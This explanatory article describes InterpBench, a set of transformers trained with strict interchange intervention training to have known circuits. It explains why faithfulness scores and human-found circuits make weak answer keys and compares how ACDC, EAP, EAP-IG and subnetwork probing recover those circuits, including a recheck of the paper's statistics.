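# InterpBench: testing circuit discovery methods on transformers with known circuits

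## Why a claimed circuit is hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. Researchers in the field often state their findings as circuits, where a circuit is a few parts of the network, connected in a specific way, that do a particular task. Such a claim is hard to check in an ordinary network because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 86 small neural networks for testing the field's methods against known answers, since the makers fixed each network's inner workings in advance.

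### Transformers as graphs

All 86 networks are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each position. At the end, the network turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is one of the models circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

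Since these components communicate only through the stream, we can draw the network as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a head or an MLP, and each edge connects one node's output to another node's input. The stream carries every output forward, so a node has edges to almost every later node, and the graph gets large. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that carries out a given task.

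Researchers test whether a node matters by replacing its output and observing the effect. They usually do this with an interchange intervention (other papers call it resample ablation or activation patching), which uses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the source and record the node's output, then run the network on the base with the recorded output in place of the node's own, letting everything downstream recompute. For example, the base could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The source could be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. If the network still predicts "Mary" when one attention head's output comes from the Gary sentence, it did not need that head to tell Mary from John, at least on this pair. If the prediction shifts towards "John", the head's original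 output was helping the network predict "Mary".

Two simpler replacements are zero ablation, which sets a node's output to zeros, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may rely on the average. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the dataset, such as which name comes next, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next.

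Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how well the network still does the task. In the example above the usual measure is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

faithfulness = (logit difference with only the circuit intact ÷ logit difference of the full network) × 100%

### What a good score proves

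Results of this kind are the main evidence in many circuit papers. Gupta and colleagues object that nobody has validated the tests themselves. A test of circuit claims deserves trust only if true circuits pass it and false ones fail, and checking this requires networks whose true circuit is already known. Researchers don't yet know the true circuit in the networks they care about, because that is what they are trying to find.

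Wrong circuits may score well often enough to matter in practice. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a network runs two identical circuits side by side and answers if either of them fires. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, even though it is only half of the mechanism.

The faithfulness score also depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, which originally scored 87%. They varied whether to ablate nodes or edges, whether to replace ablated activations with averages or with activations from another input, and whether to respect the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed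 gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

Faithfulness scores can misrank circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact network's, then checked on fresh prompts how often it gave the same answer as the network. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that gave the network's answer less often had the higher faithfulness score. They attribute this to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates those changes. When they restored selected signals from the intact network,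 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

That experiment's reference measure is also a score computed under resampling, so the experiment shows that two sensible scores disagree but doesn't establish which circuit the network really uses. The disagreement still casts doubt on faithfulness as a way to detect true circuits. The problem is worse for automated discovery, because the search optimises faithfulness.

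### Marking methods against circuits that people found

The obvious way to check an automated method is to compare its results with a circuit that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues did this for ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which intervenes on edges one at a time and prunes those with little effect. They treated discovery as classification, with edges in the published circuit as positives and all other edges as negatives. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that people had found.

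This is impressive if the published circuit is right. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits, still counts the share of published components that a circuit contains and calls this "ground-truth recovery". *MechRL* argues that people found those circuits without the reward that the agents optimise. That makes the human circuits an independent check, but it doesn't show that they are complete or correct.

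The circuit most often used as an answer key is the one Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, properly called indirect object identification (IOI). They worked backwards from the output, looking for attention heads that affected the logits directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads, and the main groups detect which name occurs twice, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

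They reported several gaps themselves. Knocking out all the main copying heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently; the largest discrepancy was 87% of the original logit difference. Measuring faithfulness would not have exposed this, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, closer than the complete circuit, which missed by 0.46. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis, although removing the first one made the network prefer the wrong name.

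Gupta and colleagues checked how well this circuit separates nodes that matter from nodes that do not. Using 10,000 samples of the IOI dataset, they swapped the outputs of nodes in GPT-2 small and recorded each node's effect, the share of input pairs for which the swap made the model's output wrong. Nodes in the circuit had a mean effect of 0.028 and a median of 0.014, compared with 0.009 and 0.008 for nodes outside it. About a quarter of the circuit's nodes had an effect no larger than that of the median node outside. The first MLP layer, which they excluded from these averages, had an effect of 0.999, so swapping its output almost always makes the answer wrong. Yet this layer is missing from both the published circuit and the version that Conmy and colleagues used to score discovery methods, so a method that reported it would be marked wrong for including it.

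The small numbers inside the circuit are partly to be expected. If backup heads take over whenever a single head fails, intervening on one head at a time will understate its effect, and Gupta and colleagues suggest redundancy as an explanation. The check therefore hardly refutes the IOI circuit, but it does make the circuit a poor ground truth for testing methods, because a mismatch could come from an error in either the method or the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which different combinations of method and metric each found a different, incomplete subset of the IOI heads. With this ground truth, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the methods. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their own ground truth was "not 100% reliable".

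Human descriptions of what a circuit's parts do can also be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in another language model, Pythia-160M, that an earlier analysis of IOI had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This finding concerns the head's label, not its place in the circuit, but both come from the same kind of manual analysis.

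### Compiling a circuit from a program

The alternative is to build a network around a circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program written in RASP into the weights of a working transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer components can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects certain positions and averages over them becomes an attention head.

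The running example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One line of the program marks each token as "x" or not, the next selects all positions up to the current one, and the last averages the marks over those positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program by first representing it as a graph and working out which values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into an MLP or attention block from a library of hand-engineered parts and assigns the blocks to layers. Finally, it reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices.

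The compiled model is not trained, so there is no doubt about where each step happens. The first MLP computes the marks because the compiler put that computation there. One can also work out the result of an intervention from the program alone. If that MLP's output is replaced with its output on an input containing no "x", every fraction must be 0.

Even when a model's mechanism is known, which edges belong in its circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined the edge from the input to the working attention head in a Tracr model for this same task. The model uses only the position of each token from that edge, and the positions are the same for every input. An interchange intervention therefore leaves this information intact and the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and the edge looks essential. Conmy and colleagues had run discovery methods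 with interchange interventions but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, which the methods failed to recover in full. Miller and colleagues ran edge-level versions of the same three methods and compared the results with the circuit that interchange interventions require. All three methods scored perfectly.

Specifying the ablation in the key solves that problem. A harder one is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. The "x"-counting model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input, and two of its four layers do nothing. Researchers think trained networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so its networks have no superposition. Discovery methods have thresholds and built-in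 assumptions that someone must tune, and tuning them on networks whose irrelevant parts are exactly zero is poor preparation for networks where every part has some small effect. Lindner and colleagues themselves call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x"-counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting model kept almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a match), apparently because it had learned a different way to encode each token's target position. Compression therefore made the models somewhat more realistic, but it removed the guarantee that they work the way the originals do. The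 gain in realism was also small, because components that were entirely zero before compression are still in the model afterwards, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench aims to provide transformers with both known circuits and realistic weights. It trains a new transformer to implement a given circuit using strict interchange intervention training, which also penalises any effect that components outside the circuit have on the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do.

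InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin, Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks track. It came out of the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. MATS lists Gupta and Kwa as its fellows on the paper. Garriga-Alonso was the mentor and proposed the project. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced ACDC, one of the methods InterpBench tests.

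Of the 86 models, 85 implement RASP programs that Tracr can compile, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The paper's evaluation covers the IOI model and 16 of the Tracr-based models, labeled the main models, but its comparison of discovery methods uses only those 16. GPT-4 wrote their programs from a few examples. Two of the programs, including the "x"-counting task, output fractions, and the other 14 output categories. Of those 14, one removes consecutive duplicate tokens, another flags spam by keyword, and another reports whether a series of numbers is rising or falling. The remaining 69 models were added after the evaluation. Ten use further programs that GPT-4 wrote for the project, and 59 use programs from TracrBench, a separate collection of RASP code.

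## How strict interchange intervention training builds in a circuit

Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, so it doesn't determine which components produce them. InterpBench specifies those components in advance and still uses gradient descent to find the weights. It builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. IIT trains a network with the same interventions that researchers use to study finished networks.

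The method needs a high-level model and an alignment. The high-level model is a program or causal graph that specifies the circuit, and the alignment assigns each of its steps to particular nodes of the transformer (the low-level model). The method trains the transformer to respond to a swap at those nodes the same way the high-level model responds to a swap at the matching step.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why correct outputs are not enough. The network computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). One hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the other computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs. The high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another, and the alignment pairs each variable with one hidden unit.

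Now suppose p is false and q is true in the base, while p is true and q is false in the source. Swapping the p variable makes the high-level model combine the source's true p with the base's true q and output "true". The same swap in the network gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail this way, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single IIT update fixed all six.

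### One training step

Gupta and colleagues call their version strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Each step starts with a base input and a source input drawn from the training data. In the "x"-counting task, the base could be x, a, c, x, with correct output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the source could be a, x, x, c, with correct output 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

The algorithm picks a random step of the high-level model, such as the one that marks whether each token is "x". It runs the high-level model on the base with the source's marks, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. It makes the same swap in the transformer, at the node aligned with that step, and updates the weights to bring the transformer's output closer to the high-level model's. Then it picks a node outside the alignment and swaps in that node's output from the source. This swap should not change the transformer's output, so the algorithm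 updates the weights to bring that output closer to the right answer for the base, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Finally, it runs the transformer on the base without any swap and again updates the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer.

To write this as formulas, let H be the high-level model and T the transformer, and let T(b; U←s) be the transformer's output on base b when node U takes the value it has on source s. The three losses, each summed over pairs of inputs, are:

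IIT loss = D( H(b; V←s), T(b; Π(V)←s) )

strictness loss = D( y, T(b; U←s) )

behaviour loss = D( y, T(b) )

V is a step of the high-level model, Π(V) is the set of nodes aligned with it, U is a non-aligned node, and y is the correct output for the base input. D measures how far apart two outputs are, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and mean squared error for numerical ones.

The IIT loss trains the transformer to put each step's information in the place the alignment assigns to it, and to use it from there as the high-level model does. The strictness loss trains it to ignore variation in the other nodes. The behaviour loss trains it to be accurate when there is no intervention, to stop it from overfitting to the other two losses, which are computed only with an activation from another input swapped in.

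Each loss has its own weight. In a test on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best average results when the strictness weight was half that of each of the other two losses. A lower strictness weight let non-aligned nodes affect the output more often, while a higher one made the aligned nodes match the high-level model less well. The best setting also depends on the task. The weights for the 16 main program-based models range from 0.4 to 10, and the "x"-counting model uses 10.

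### The gap in plain IIT

Of the three losses, only the strictness loss is new. Geiger and colleagues had already proposed the other two and proved that if the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every aligned swap has the same effect on the output in both. They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, and tried the method on image, navigation and language tasks. Their guarantee is too weak for testing circuit discovery because it covers only the nodes in the alignment. The rest of the network can do anything that doesn't disturb those swaps.

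Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the target function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose, using made-up values, that the nodes are A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, the output is A + B + C, and A is the aligned node. B and C always cancel, so the network's output is correct for every x.

Take 1 as the base and 4 as the source. Without a swap, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5.

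| Node swapped | Output | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 |

Plain IIT swaps only A, and that swap gives the correct output for every pair of inputs, so the IIT and behaviour losses are both zero and there is no error left to correct. Yet B and C still affect the output, so a discovery method that correctly reported them would be marked wrong against the answer key. Strict IIT also swaps B and C, and with squared error each of these swaps gives a strictness loss of 9. That loss reaches zero only when neither node's value affects the output.

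Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a smaller loophole, which is that non-aligned nodes can still contribute a constant. If A computes 3x, B always outputs 2 and C always outputs 0, then swapping A gives 12 + 2 = 14 and swapping B or C changes nothing. All three losses are zero, although part of the function is outside the circuit. They also point out that the loss only holds non-aligned nodes constant on inputs from the task, so these nodes may behave differently on other inputs.

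### From programs to heads and MLPs

For the program-based models, the high-level model is the transformer that Tracr compiles from the program. Gupta and colleagues map each compiled MLP to the new transformer's MLP in the same layer, and each compiled attention head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The alignment treats each head as a whole, so training doesn't constrain how computation is divided among its internal parts.

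Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer, while the new ones have up to four. The spare heads are not part of the circuit, so a discovery method can wrongly include them. If every head belonged to the circuit, a method that reported all of them would make no mistakes on heads.

The new models also have attention heads half as wide as those in the compiled models, a residual stream as wide as all the heads in a layer together, and an MLP four times as wide as the stream. Some are extremely small. The model that doubles each number in a sequence has two layers, four heads of width 1 per layer, a stream of 4 dimensions, and 384 weights besides embeddings and biases, according to data Iván Arcuschin published with *Add new models*, an update to the collection's download page.

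Many programs also compile to the same circuit, so the collection's circuits vary much less than its tasks. A program that processes each token separately, such as by taking its sine or absolute value, needs an MLP but no attention. Of the ten models in Arcuschin's update, seven have identical lists of circuit edges. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reused the collection in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, they set aside 48 models because each had the same circuit as one of 8 others.

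For each of the main models, Gupta and colleagues generated between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs and took the correct outputs from the compiled model. They trained the transformer until it reached 100% on two measures over a separate validation set. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of aligned swaps after which the transformer and the high-level model give the same output. The second, the strict version, is the share of non-aligned swaps that leave the transformer's output unchanged. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

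Instead of a program, the IOI model uses a hand-coded simplification of the Mary-and-John circuit from GPT-2 small as its high-level model. This has three steps. A duplicate-token step finds where the repeated name first occurred, an inhibition step copies the name from that position, and a name-mover step raises the logits of all the other names. The transformer has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and the alignment assigns each step to a whole layer. This is coarser than the alignment for the program-based models, because it fixes which layer performs each step but lets gradient descent determine how the layer's components divide the work. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token, where the answer belongs, and ordinary next-token training covers the rest of the sentence. The download page also lists a second IOI model, trained on next-token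 prediction, so Tan and colleagues count 84 program-based models and two IOI models among the 86.

### Testing IIT against SIIT

To test whether the strictness loss matters in practice, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models on the 16 main tasks with the same settings but a strictness weight of zero, which is plain IIT. These models also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, so they were perfect by IIT's own standard. They then measured node effects as they had in GPT-2 small, swapping one node at a time and counting how often the output became wrong. For tasks with numerical outputs, a change of 0.05 or more counted as wrong.

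In the IIT models, several nodes outside the circuit had large effects. In the SIIT models, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit was 0.09, in the "x"-counting model, and in the other 15 models it was at most 0.04. Most nodes outside the circuit had no measurable effect. Most nodes inside it had very large effects, and in 11 of the 16 models, swapping any node in the circuit changed the output practically every time. The split is just as clear in the IOI model, where effects were at least 0.48 inside the circuit and at most 0.001 outside. The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small showed no such clear split.

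Some aligned nodes have small effects, which isn't necessarily a fault. A swap can change the output only if the node takes different values on the base and source inputs and the difference matters for the answer. In the model that simply returns its input, at least one aligned node has an effect of 0. Since the transformer had to match the compiled model under the same swaps, the compiled circuit presumably also contains a node with no effect.

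Node effect misses changes too small to flip the answer, so the researchers also measured how far each swap moved the output probabilities away from the right answer. They scaled the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means the output is as wrong as if the whole network had run on the source. On five randomly chosen tasks, non-aligned nodes scored low in the SIIT models and mostly high in the IIT models.

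Plain IIT does not prevent gradient descent from putting parts of the computation outside the circuit, and the comparison shows that this does happen. The comparison is weaker evidence that the SIIT circuits are correct, because the test repeats the kind of swap that SIIT trains on. The test also swaps one node at a time, so it can miss a node's role when another node compensates for the swap.

### Backup behaviour and the revised recipe

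Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) took up this possibility in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. They consider a model with three attention heads and one MLP, where the circuit consists of one head and the MLP. The original strictness loss swaps only one of the two spare heads, those outside the circuit, at a time, so the other is always intact. Both spare heads could learn to do the same job as the circuit's head, and the MLP could compare all three outputs and discard any that differs from the other two. Swapping either spare head alone would then leave the model's output unchanged, even though both were helping to produce it. This backup behaviour is similar to what Wang and colleagues found among the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small.

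InterpBench fixes this by including each non-aligned node in the swap with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, and swapping all the chosen nodes at once. With two spare heads, training swaps both in a quarter of the steps, so the network must produce the right output using the circuit alone. Choosing at random also works better than always swapping every non-aligned node. In the 3x + 2 example, swapping B and C together gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, so the two errors cancel and don't affect the loss. Half of the random draws swap exactly one of them, which makes the error show up in the loss.

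Anders and Garriga-Alonso present backup behaviour as speculation, and they don't compare models trained under the two sampling rules. So nobody has shown that the 16 main program-based models, all trained with the original recipe, have backup behaviour. But the node-effect test couldn't have detected it, because it also swaps one node at a time.

Their other main change concerns the updates. The original algorithm updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update on the sum had given worse results. Anders reproduced this and found it troubling, since the network was in effect looking for the minimum of three different functions in turn. He suspected the optimiser, Adam, which scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. At the default setting of 0.999 this average reaches back about a thousand updates, and separate updates for each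 loss may give it time to settle. When he lowered the setting to 0.9, which shortens the memory to about ten updates, training on the summed loss converged:

total loss = w₁ × IIT loss + w₂ × strictness loss + w₃ × behaviour loss

InterpBench also lowered the learning rate during training and checked interchange accuracy on every aligned node at each validation, whereas the earlier code checked a single node per batch.

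Gupta and colleagues adopted the summed loss, the new Adam setting, the falling learning rate and the random sampling for the 69 models they added later. They also relaxed the stopping rule from 100% to 99.9%, according to the settings in Arcuschin's update. The finished models all have an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 99.9%. Their strict accuracy is above 99.9% for all but one, which counts how often each token occurs and reached 99.62%. Strict accuracy is the more demanding measure if it uses the same random sampling as the training, because a model then has to withstand many swaps at once.

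SIIT still fails on many programs. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs from the TracrBench collection and tested whether each trained transformer, reloaded from its saved weights, behaved like its program on new inputs. Of the 30, 21 failed this test and another didn't compile in time, which left 8. These failures do little harm if someone checks for them, because the transformer gives wrong answers. But InterpBench was released with at least one defective model, which Tan and colleagues had to exclude.

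### Several circuits in one model

Every InterpBench model does a single task, whereas a language model does many tasks with the same components. One result is that language models have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Anders and Garriga-Alonso developed their recipe to train models with both polysemantic neurons and known circuits. They hoped to use these models to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool meant to separate a network's mixed activations into individual features. Gupta and colleagues had left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because models with one task have too few features.

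They started with four small tasks: deciding whether parentheses balance, deciding whether there are more left than right parentheses, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. They wrote a high-level model for each by hand and checked that SIIT could train each one into a transformer separately. They then combined tasks, starting each input with a token that identifies its task. The combined high-level model runs all the individual ones and returns the relevant answer. The alignment gives the circuits separate attention heads but the same MLPs, and it reserves one more head for reading the task token.

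Swaps between tasks can leave no right answer to train towards. For example, if the base belongs to a parenthesis task and the source to a letter task, swapping the task token can give a high-level model symbols outside its vocabulary. The researchers replaced such symbols with random ones from the correct vocabulary, and described the whole procedure as messy.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the trained models, but Anders ran out of time before he could check whether the shared MLPs contain polysemantic neurons, and they never got to test sparse autoencoders on the models. The results of such a test would also be hard to interpret. If an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the autoencoder could be at fault, or SIIT might not have built the circuit as intended, and they had no way to tell which.

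## How ACDC and other discovery methods scored

Because the circuits were fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues could grade a discovery method's answer edge by edge. They ran five methods on the 16 main program-based models. Only ACDC removes edges and measures the effect. The other four (EAP, EAP-IG, Node SP and Edge SP) rely on gradients, which give the output's rate of change with respect to an activation or a mask.

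### How the methods choose edges

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes ACDC as working backwards from the network's output to its input. At each node, ACDC takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with the value from a source input, and measures how much further the output moves from the original. If the extra change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the remaining edges without it. Otherwise, it restores the edge before moving on to the next.

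Because the removals accumulate, the order in which ACDC tests edges can affect its result. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. ACDC discards the first one it tests, since removing it doesn't change the output. Removing the second then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it and reports only one of the two edges.

ACDC has to run the network at least once for every edge it tests, which is slow in a large model. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together, using one run on the base, one on the source, and one backward pass that computes the gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is:

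estimated effect = (u's output on the source − u's output on the base) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input, on the base)

The metric is a measure of the network's output, such as its loss, and the edges with the largest estimates form the circuit.

This estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activation during the swap. For example, a metric might equal an activation up to 1 and stay at 1 above that. If the activation is 3 on the base and 0 on the source, the swap lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and the edge looks irrelevant.

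EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between base and source. Gupta and colleagues used 10 points. In the example, the slope is 0 from 3 down to 1, which is two thirds of the path, and 1 from 1 down to 0. With enough points, the average is 1/3, and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives each node a mask, a number that determines how much of the node's output is passed on. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the network's output close to the original, while a penalty pushes them towards zero. The nodes whose masks stay high form the circuit. This original version is called Node SP, while Edge SP learns a mask for each edge instead.

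### From edges to a score

Each method has a setting that makes its circuits larger or smaller: a threshold for ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, and the strength of the penalty for the two versions of SP. Gupta and colleagues varied the setting and compared each resulting circuit with the known one, using two rates:

true positive rate = circuit edges found ÷ all circuit edges

false positive rate = other edges included ÷ all other edges

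The edge AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For a method that ranks edges by a score, it equals the chance that a random circuit edge ranks above a random edge outside the circuit. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

The discovery methods split each attention head into a query, a key and a value part. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it passes on. But strict interchange intervention training only fixes the role of whole heads, so the known circuits don't specify which part should matter. Gupta and colleagues therefore converted the parts to whole heads in both the discovered and the known circuits before comparing them. If a circuit contains a head's query part, for example, it counts as containing the whole head. This makes the test more lenient,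 because a method gets full credit for a head after finding any part of it.

Node SP returns nodes rather than edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if both of its nodes were in the circuit. They call this a simplification, and it works against Node SP. Suppose the true circuit is a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds C. If Node SP correctly picks all three nodes, the rule also adds the edge from A to C, which is a false positive.

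### The 2024 results

ACDC tended to score higher than each of the other methods, but the margins varied greatly. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly drawn task is higher than the other method's on a second random draw, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The last column is a recalculation not in the paper.

| ACDC compared with | Published p-value | Effect size | p-value from an unpaired U-test |
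|---|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 | 0.00008 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both versions of SP and than EAP, but statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Some tasks were exceptions, such as Case 33, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even. On that task, every method except EAP scored higher than ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work.

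The result for Node SP differs from what Conmy and colleagues found when they introduced ACDC. They compared the methods on a few tasks, mostly using circuits that people had found by hand, and SP did about as well as ACDC. Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers, so the newer one isn't an independent test of ACDC, although its models and their known circuits are public.

Better answer keys may explain the change, since errors in a key can hide real differences between methods. But the edge rule probably explains part of ACDC's lead. When SP learns masks for edges, it no longer needs the rule, and the effect size falls from 0.74 to 0.54. So the evidence that ACDC beats SP as a general approach is much weaker than the comparison with Node SP suggests.

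### Checking the statistics

The paper names the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which pools each method's 16 scores without regard to task. The published p-values appear to come from a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods task by task. With 16 tasks, the differences can have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of signs, so an exact p-value from this test is a whole number divided by 65,536. Five of the paper's ten p-values fit this pattern, including the one for ACDC against Node SP (28/65,536 = 0.000427). The other five may be approximations, which statistical software often uses when two methods tie on a task.

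We can also work out roughly what the U-test would have given, because its statistic follows from the effect size. For Node SP:

U = 0.742 × 16 × 16 ≈ 190

z = (190 − 128) ÷ 26.5 ≈ 2.3

Here 128 is the value expected if the methods are equally good, and 26.5 is the standard deviation without ties. This gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is about 45 times the published value.

So the paper probably gives the wrong name for a reasonable test. All the methods ran on the same tasks, and comparing them task by task keeps differences in task difficulty from obscuring differences between methods. If the test was paired, the p-value of 2/65,536 for Edge SP against EAP is the smallest possible and means that Edge SP scored higher on all 16 tasks. The p-value of 4/65,536 for ACDC against EAP would then mean that ACDC scored higher on every task except the one where the two scores were closest.

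ACDC's lead over Edge SP is less secure. The effect size is 0.54, just below the paper's threshold of 0.56 for a small effect. The paper also makes ten comparisons between methods, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and the p-value for this comparison is 0.028. The result would pass the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings.

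The results also don't support Gupta and colleagues' statement that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC". The difference between the two was not significant, but with 16 tasks the test could have missed a real one. The effect size for ACDC against EAP-IG is slightly larger than for ACDC against Edge SP, though only the Edge SP comparison was significant. I would read the results as placing ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge SP close together, with Node SP behind them and EAP clearly last.

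### Why EAP did badly

Gupta and colleagues inspected the models by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest that training to 100% on both interchange measures made the gradients small, and that this could explain why SP and EAP did worse than ACDC.

The gradients must be misleading about which edges matter, as well as small. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, the ranking of the edges and EAP's AUROC would stay the same. Gradients could mislead if the output has levelled off, as in the example where the slope at 3 is zero. For classification tasks, EAP used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat once a model is almost certain of the right answer, even though swapping in another input's activation can still change the answer completely. EAP-IG also samples points away from the flat region, which would explain why it did well on the same models.

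Zhang and Wang (2026) support this account with a later analysis of ordinary language models, *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They compared gradient estimates with the exact effects of swapping activations in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They split the error into a part due to curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes along the swap, and a smaller remainder. The curvature behind the error came mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the swap. This curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the swapped component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

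The errors can be large enough to hide an important component. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its exact effect on the Mary-and-John task but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Across the five heads with the largest effects on that task, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients with 10 steps reduced this error to 3%. In another model, Pythia-410M, the method reduced the error only from 22% to 17%.

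Zhang and Wang did not test InterpBench models, and Gupta and colleagues did not check whether stopping training earlier would make EAP more accurate. The explanation also fits SP less well, because edge SP depends on gradients too but scored almost as high as ACDC.

### Exact patching on a second IOI model

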